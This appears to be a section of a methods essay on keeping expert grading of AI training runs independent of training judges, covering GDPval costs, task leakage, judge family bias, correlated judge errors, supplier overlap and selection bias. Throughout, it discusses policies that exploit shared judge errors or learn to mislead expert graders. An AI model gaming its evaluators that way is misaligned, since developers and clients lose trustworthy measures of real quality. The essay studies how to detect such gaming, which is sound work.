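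For a run of that size, waiting is the right choice. At an assumed price of $2.50 per processor-hour, the whole run costs about $1,400, as much as 17 expert comparisons. The developer loses almost nothing by training to the end, saving the checkpoints and having experts grade a few of them afterwards. A run on 10,000 processors costs $600,000 a day at the same price, more than twice the cost of detecting a five-point fall. Early warning is worth a great deal in that case, so the developer might keep several hundred graders on call or pause the run while they work.

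There is more time for grading between releases than during training. OpenAI published GDPval figures for four finished models between December 2025 and April 2026. That pace leaves about a month between releases, enough for nine full-time graders to complete the 780 direct comparisons needed to detect a five-point decline from one release to the next. The grades have to arrive before the launch decision, though, or the developer can only respond by rolling the model back, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. The developer could start grading a late checkpoint a few weeks before launch and use the last part of the budget on the final candidate.

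Comparing each release only with its predecessor can hide a slow decline. Suppose each new model wins 48% of comparisons with the one before it. A check with 780 comparisons would detect that difference only about one time in five. After five such releases, the newest model would win only about 40% of comparisons with the original, and the same check would almost certainly detect that. Keeping one old release as a permanent opponent requires one extra round of grading but catches a decline that each check against the previous release would probably miss.

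## What makes a check independent of the training signal

If experts make the same mistake as the training judge, their grades can't reveal that a policy is exploiting that mistake. For instance, if both favor headings and tables, a policy that adds them raises both scores and leaves the gap between the scores unchanged.

A check can share errors with the training signal through the tasks, the criteria, the graders, the companies that supply the graders, or the organization that runs the check. Independence in one of these does not make up for a lack of independence in another. For example, a nurse who has never seen the training rubric is still a poor check on a care plan if the policy was trained on the same patient's case.

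### Tasks

OpenAI has published 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, so any developer can train on them, either deliberately or because a web crawl picked them up. The public dataset contains more than requests and files. One record, shown in the documentation of the benchmarking software EvalScope, lists human-written criteria with points attached, such as two points for an Excel file with the right name and up to five for overall formatting and style. A developer who used these criteria in the reward would be training the policy on the evaluation's own marking scheme.

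A policy can also train on tasks that merely resemble GDPval's. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), by a team at Tencent and Fudan University, describes software that built about 16,700 tasks from professionals' descriptions of their workflows and from real files on the web. The team then trained models to imitate agents that had worked on the tasks. A base model with 35 billion parameters went from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval. A 27-billion-parameter model that had already received further training went only from 79.4 to 82.4, so most of the base model's gain probably comes from learning to work as an agent at all.

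Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphForge*, trained a policy on tasks similar to GDPval's and then checked for leakage. They had drawn their tasks from O*NET, the occupation database behind GDPval, so some overlap was likely. None of their 39,201 training files matched any of GDPval's 260 files, and the 20 most similar passages shared only number sequences and PowerPoint placeholder text. The training covered 13 of GDPval's 44 occupations. If the policy had gained mainly from familiarity with those occupations, it should have improved most on their tasks. It won 69% of comparisons with its untrained version on the 65 tasks from covered occupations and 74% on the other 155. The confidence interval is still consistent with an advantage of up to eight points for the covered tasks.

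Su and colleagues conclude that the policy learned transferable skills. Their audit makes memorization unlikely, but an automated judge decided the GDPval comparisons, and another model had selected the training examples by score. A habit that model judges score highly would transfer to new occupations just as a skill would, and only human graders could tell the two apart.

Testing a model in the same software it trained in can overstate its progress. The Tencent and Fudan team trained one model on examples produced in Claude Code, a program in which the model reads files and runs commands, and another on examples from a rival program, OpenClaw. On a benchmark run in Claude Code, the first model scored 24.2 and the second 16.1. On a benchmark run in OpenClaw, the second model led by 6.2 points. A model's score in the program it trained in may therefore reflect familiarity with that program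 as well as skill. The size of this effect varies, since Su and colleagues trained in one program and found nearly the same gain in another.

New tasks remove the risk of memorization until developers can train on them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, 83 tasks by the data company Snorkel AI that add 36 occupations missing from GDPval. Some use source material from 2026, which a model trained earlier can't have seen. But the team is preparing the tasks, rubrics and professionals' deliverables for release, after which developers can train on them.

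A developer might use fresh tasks to measure how much a policy has learned from the public ones. Suppose experts grade two checkpoints on the 220 public tasks and on 220 fresh ones, with one grade per output. If the win rate rises more on the public tasks, the policy has probably learned something specific to them. However, each rise has a standard error of about 4.8 points, and the difference between them has one of about 6.7, so the difference must be at least 19 points for the test to be likely to detect it. With GDPWorks' 83 tasks as the fresh set, it must be at least about 25 points. It makes more sense to run the whole check on unpublished tasks.

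In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of private test sets in its overall index to 40%, to make the index harder for laboratories to game. It also removed GDPval-AA, which uses the public GDPval tasks. Its *AA-Briefcase v1.1* keeps all 91 tasks private and offers a separate public project that shows the format but doesn't count towards the results. Even private tasks aren't completely secret when an outsider tests a model through its developer's own service, because every request and file passes through the developer's servers. Only the developer's policies and contracts stop it from training on them.

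### Criteria

An expert who only fills in the training rubric will miss whatever the rubric omits. The same problem is harder to see when one model does several jobs. Su and colleagues used GLM-5.2 to write the tasks and criteria, produce the example solutions and judge them. To test the judge, they damaged finished deliverables. When they deleted a worksheet that a criterion referred to, the score for that criterion fell by 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed rows, numbers or citations instead, it fell by only 0.013 to 0.022, about as much as scores on unrelated criteria changed. A policy trained against this judge would get little reward for correct numbers, and a check with the same criteria and judge would miss the errors too.

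Different kinds of criteria seem to miss different faults. The Tencent and Fudan team compared three ways of selecting 1,000 training examples: programs that checked exact values, a model judge that rated the content, and the average of the two. The resulting models scored 10.9, 11.2 and 15.4, respectively, on APEX, a benchmark of professional work. The comparison is small and concerns the choice of training examples, but the same logic applies to a check on training.

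The experts should get a question that the rubric doesn't answer, such as which of two plans they would give to the patient. They also have to fill in the rubric, to show whether the judge misapplied it or the rubric left something out. They should compare the plans and write down their reasons before filling in the rubric, because a nurse who has just ticked 20 criteria will probably compare the plans with those criteria in mind. The written reasons will also show which faults the rubric doesn't cover.

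### Graders

OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader for GDPval agreed less with human experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Part of the reason could be that strong work is hard to tell from a professional's, but that affects the experts too, so their agreement with each other serves as a control. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader's agreement with experts came closest to that level on work by other companies' models. This suggests a family effect, in which the grader's judgments differ more from the experts' when it grades work by related models.

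The grader's lower agreement with experts on OpenAI models' work does not prove that it favored those models, because a grader that was too harsh on them would also agree less with experts. Comparing the grader's average verdicts with the experts' would settle the question. If, say, the experts gave GPT-5 a win rate of 40% and the grader gave it 48%, while both gave Claude 45%, the grader would favor its own family by eight points.

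Studies of other judges disagree about how common such preferences are:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models of their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B even marked its own outputs down. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the bias.
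- *Who Judges Matters* (2026) had judges from four families judge the same pairs of outputs and found a preference for the judge's own family in all four. Much of the effect went along with how probable the judge itself found the text.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference in any of three families. It compared each judge's scores with a human's on the same answers and then subtracted the average effect of judges from other families. The remaining preferences were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

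The differences may come from the models or the methods, so a developer can't assume either that a judge is neutral or that it is biased. Applying the method in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* to a checkpoint would take little extra work, since the expert check already supplies the human scores it requires.

If a judge prefers text that it finds probable, a policy trained against a GPT judge might gradually write more like a GPT model, and a second GPT judge would then score its writing higher too. The developer would see both scores rise and conclude that the gain was real.

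To reduce judges' bias towards their own model families, Artificial Analysis draws one of three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for each AA-Briefcase verdict. GDPval-AA's panel has the same composition. If each judge gave its own family a bonus of six points, a model from one of these companies would receive about two points on average, because its own family's judge would grade a third of its comparisons. Models from other developers, such as Chinese open models, would receive none. The panel therefore makes the bias smaller and equal among the three companies, but leaves everyone else at a slight disadvantage. A constant bonus cancels out when a developer compares two checkpoints of the same policy.

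Errors common to all families don't cancel, and a panel can't remove them. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on 1,000 items with known answers. Nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more would hardly help, because the value can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6. On 51 of the items, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened less than once.

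*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten openly available judges. Together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and to between 2.9 and 3.4 on two other datasets. Varying the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families, but even there the ten were equivalent to only 3.4 independent judges. The errors are probably shared because models from different companies learn from much the same text and from similar human preferences, though these results don't establish the cause.

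During training, the policy can learn to produce the kind of output that all the judges misgrade, so an error they share on only 5% of a fixed set of items can become more common.

Professionals bring different knowledge to the task and can consult records such as a patient's chart, which is the main reason to pay for them. They are not fully independent of model judges, since polished presentation can mislead both. The developer also has to make sure that professionals do the grading themselves. If an accountant asks a chatbot which spreadsheet is better, the developer is paying a professional for a model's judgment. The developer also has to track whether AI helped produce the professional's deliverable that the model's work is compared with. GDPWorks keeps separate versions by experts alone and by experts with AI, so graders know which one they are comparing with the model's work.

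### Suppliers

Few developers recruit nurses and tax advisers directly. Specialized companies do it for them, and several of these both sell training data and publish benchmarks of professional work. Surge AI, for example, sells ready-made data and reinforcement learning environments, and offers to design a client's benchmarks, training data and feedback loops with its own expert workforce. One of its published benchmarks, *DAYJOB* (2026), contains 50 tax assignments. Tax experts wrote the assignments and grading criteria, and other experts reviewed them in three stages. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. Another Surge benchmark, GDP.pdf, makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis's index.

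Scale AI is in a similar position because it sells training data and also published PRBench and helped build the Remote Labor Index. Snorkel AI offers a dataset called GDPval+, which it describes as a harder, more interactive extension of OpenAI's idea. Kan and colleagues got all the legal tasks in GDPx from one of its 14 suppliers.

These facts show that the same companies work on both training and evaluation, but not that the same professionals do. Surge lists former employers for some of its tax experts, which doesn't show whether they also wrote training rubrics. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues thank "vendor partners" without naming them, but they do say that most task reviewers came from the group that had written the tasks and that OpenAI recruited additional experts for grading.

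If the same people wrote training rubrics and graded the evaluation, the check would be weaker even if nobody leaked a task. Suppose a tax adviser writes training rubrics that all reward a summary table on the first page. The policy learns to start with a table. When the adviser later grades the policy's work, she prefers it because the table is where she thinks it belongs. Another adviser who has never worked on rubrics might find the table useless.

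A benchmark can be less independent of training when the same company supplies both, even if different people work on each. A company that sells tax environments and runs a tax benchmark probably uses similar files, instructions and standards of good work in both. A developer that buys the environments may then improve its model's benchmark score without improving the model's work for taxpayers. This can happen even if the company tries hard to keep the two projects apart.

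A developer can reduce the risk by buying the check from a company that has not supplied training data for the same occupation. If only one company has enough qualified people, the contract can require it to give every contributor a permanent anonymous number and to exclude from grading anyone whose number appears in the training data. The developer could also recruit a few graders through a professional association and compare their verdicts with those of the supplier's graders on the same outputs. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the supplier's graders, although some disagreement is normal among any graders.

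### Organizations

A developer that grades its own model benefits from a good result and decides which results to publish. OpenAI's first GDPval results show that this doesn't have to corrupt the comparison, since a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first. But a developer can affect the result without being dishonest, through its choice of prompt, tools, rule for ties and date of the check, and by deciding whether to repeat a check that looks wrong. People naturally look harder for mistakes in bad results than in good ones, and checks repeated only after bad results will look too favorable on average.

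Outside evaluators have less reason to prefer a particular result, but they usually have less information. Artificial Analysis tests models after release. It can compare successive releases, but it doesn't have checkpoints from the training run or the training judge's scores. It also can't search the training data for its own tasks, as Su and colleagues did for GDPval's tasks.

The two could divide the work without the developer having to hand over an unreleased model:

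1. The developer registers a plan with the evaluator, including the checkpoints, the number of grades and the rule for raising an alarm.
2. The evaluator sends its private tasks, and the developer runs two checkpoints on them and returns the outputs within a few hours under the labels A and B.
3. The developer also submits the training judge's scores for those outputs, before it sees any expert verdict.
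4. The evaluator's professionals grade the outputs, without knowing which checkpoint is the later one.
5. The evaluator calculates the change in the gap and reports it by an agreed date, whatever the result.

This design still requires some trust in the developer, who could generate several outputs per task and return only the best. An evaluator with staff inside the company could watch the runs or repeat a random sample of them. The tasks are also no longer private after a check, so each check needs new ones.

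### What repeated use does to a check

A check that starts out independent can lose its independence when the developer acts on the results. A developer who uses the expert check to choose the best of ten checkpoints is optimizing for it, slowly and by hand. This is a form of best-of-n sampling, with checkpoints in place of outputs and the expert check in place of the reward model.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, each with a true win rate of 44%. Experts grade each one on 220 tasks, with one grade per task, so the standard error is √(0.25/220), or 3.4 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will have a measured win rate of about 49%, 5.2 points too high.

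| Equally good checkpoints compared | Expected overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points |
| 20 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 8.5 points |

If all ten checkpoints do the same 220 tasks, some of the luck affects them all equally and doesn't change which one is chosen. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the overstatement falls to about 3.7 points.

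Real checkpoints differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer usually helps somewhat. If true win rates vary with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the same size as the measurement error, the winner will appear about 7.4 points above the average, and half of that lead will be real. It therefore makes sense for the developer to pick the winner, but not to quote its score, which will tend to be too high.

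Su and colleagues made three variants of one trained model, changing only how they selected additional training examples. On GDPval's 220 tasks, the variants scored +34, +7 and −9 Elo points relative to the starting model. A 34-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, which would look like progress in an announcement. But the +34 variant did worse than the +7 variant on the study's two other benchmarks, and the team treated the GDPval differences as too noisy to support a conclusion.

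Picking the checkpoint with the highest expert score favors checkpoints that got lucky. If some checkpoints mislead experts better than others, it also tends to favor those, and their advantage does not depend on the particular tasks chosen. The same problem arises when developers adjust the rubric, the weights or the training data until the expert score improves. After enough rounds, the policy suits the check's graders and its type of task better than it suits clients.

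The simplest remedy for selection bias is to have experts grade the chosen checkpoint on new tasks before the final claim. Having new experts regrade the old outputs would remove only the luck in the grading, since the checkpoint may really have done better than usual on those tasks. A new set of 220 tasks with one grade each would cost about $98,000 at GDPval's wage estimates, of which $79,000 is for the professionals' deliverables and $19,000 for the grading. The resulting estimate would have no selection bias, but its standard error would be 3.4 points. The graders should also be new, in case the checkpoint is good at misleading the original experts.

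Limiting the number of checks also helps, as the table shows. The developer can set the limit before training begins and record every check, including those that led to no decision. It can also limit what each check reveals. A training team that learns only whether there was a detectable decline has much less to optimize for than one that receives the verdict and written reasons for each task.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues developed a more formal method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A holdout is data that analysts set aside to test a conclusion, and it normally works only once. Their algorithm stands between the analyst and the holdout. Applied to an expert check, it would need two sets of tasks from the same source, an open one that the team may study and a sealed one:

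1. The team asks for the win rate of a checkpoint.
2. The algorithm compares the results on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the result from the open set, and the team learns almost nothing new about the sealed one.
3. If they differ by more, the team has overfitted to the open set. The algorithm then returns the sealed result with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
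4. When the budget is used up, the sealed set is retired.

With a threshold of ten points, a checkpoint that scored 52% on the open set and 50% on the sealed set would get the answer 52%, because the gap is under the threshold. If the team then tuned the policy until it scored 64% on the open set while the sealed score stayed at 50%, the answer would be 50% plus or minus a little noise. Dwork and colleagues proved that an analyst can safely ask a very large number of questions in this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In their simulation with purely random data, reusing an ordinary holdout made a worthless classifier look much better than guessing, and the reusable holdout did not.

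The method is a poor fit for small expert checks. With 220 tasks in each set, the two results differ by chance with a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the threshold has to be around ten points to avoid false alarms, and smaller amounts of overfitting would go unnoticed. The method also needs expert grades on both sets for every question. It only protects against fitting a particular sample of tasks. If the policy has learned to mislead professionals in general, it will do so on both sets, and the algorithm will detect no difference. The method's most useful lesson for expert checks is that the training team should learn as little as possible from the sealed tasks.

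### When expert grades belong in training

Some developers would reject keeping expert grades out of training. Professional judgment is the best information they have about quality, and they pay a great deal for it. If lawyers find that a policy invents contract clauses, the developer should use that finding to improve the reward. Refusing to do so to keep the measurement independent would leave a known fault in the product.

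This argument is right about the fault, but it doesn't require the developer to train on every grade. If Aouad and colleagues' formula for reward models applies, adding 500 comparisons to 5,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 0.6%. The same 500 could instead detect a ten-point fall in the win rate. The formula describes ordinary comparisons, though, and a targeted finding such as the invented clauses may help training far more than an average comparison. So the developer should train on the kinds of fault that experts discover and reserve enough grading capacity to measure whether those faults have disappeared.

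Training and the check have to use entirely separate tasks and people. If a lawyer's verdict on one memo goes into training and her verdict on another version of the same memo goes into the check, the policy has already trained on the case. If her grades on other cases have shaped the reward, the check measures how well the policy has learned her preferences. A developer with 40 lawyers might assign ten permanently to the check and let the other 30 write rubrics, correct outputs and grade training examples. The reserved lawyers' tasks, client files, model answers and written reasons have to stay with a team that doesn't train the policy.

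After a run ends and the developer has published its result, the sealed tasks and grades can go into the next run's training data, provided that a new set is ready to replace them. The reserved lawyers then need to change roles too, because the next run's reward will already reflect their judgments.
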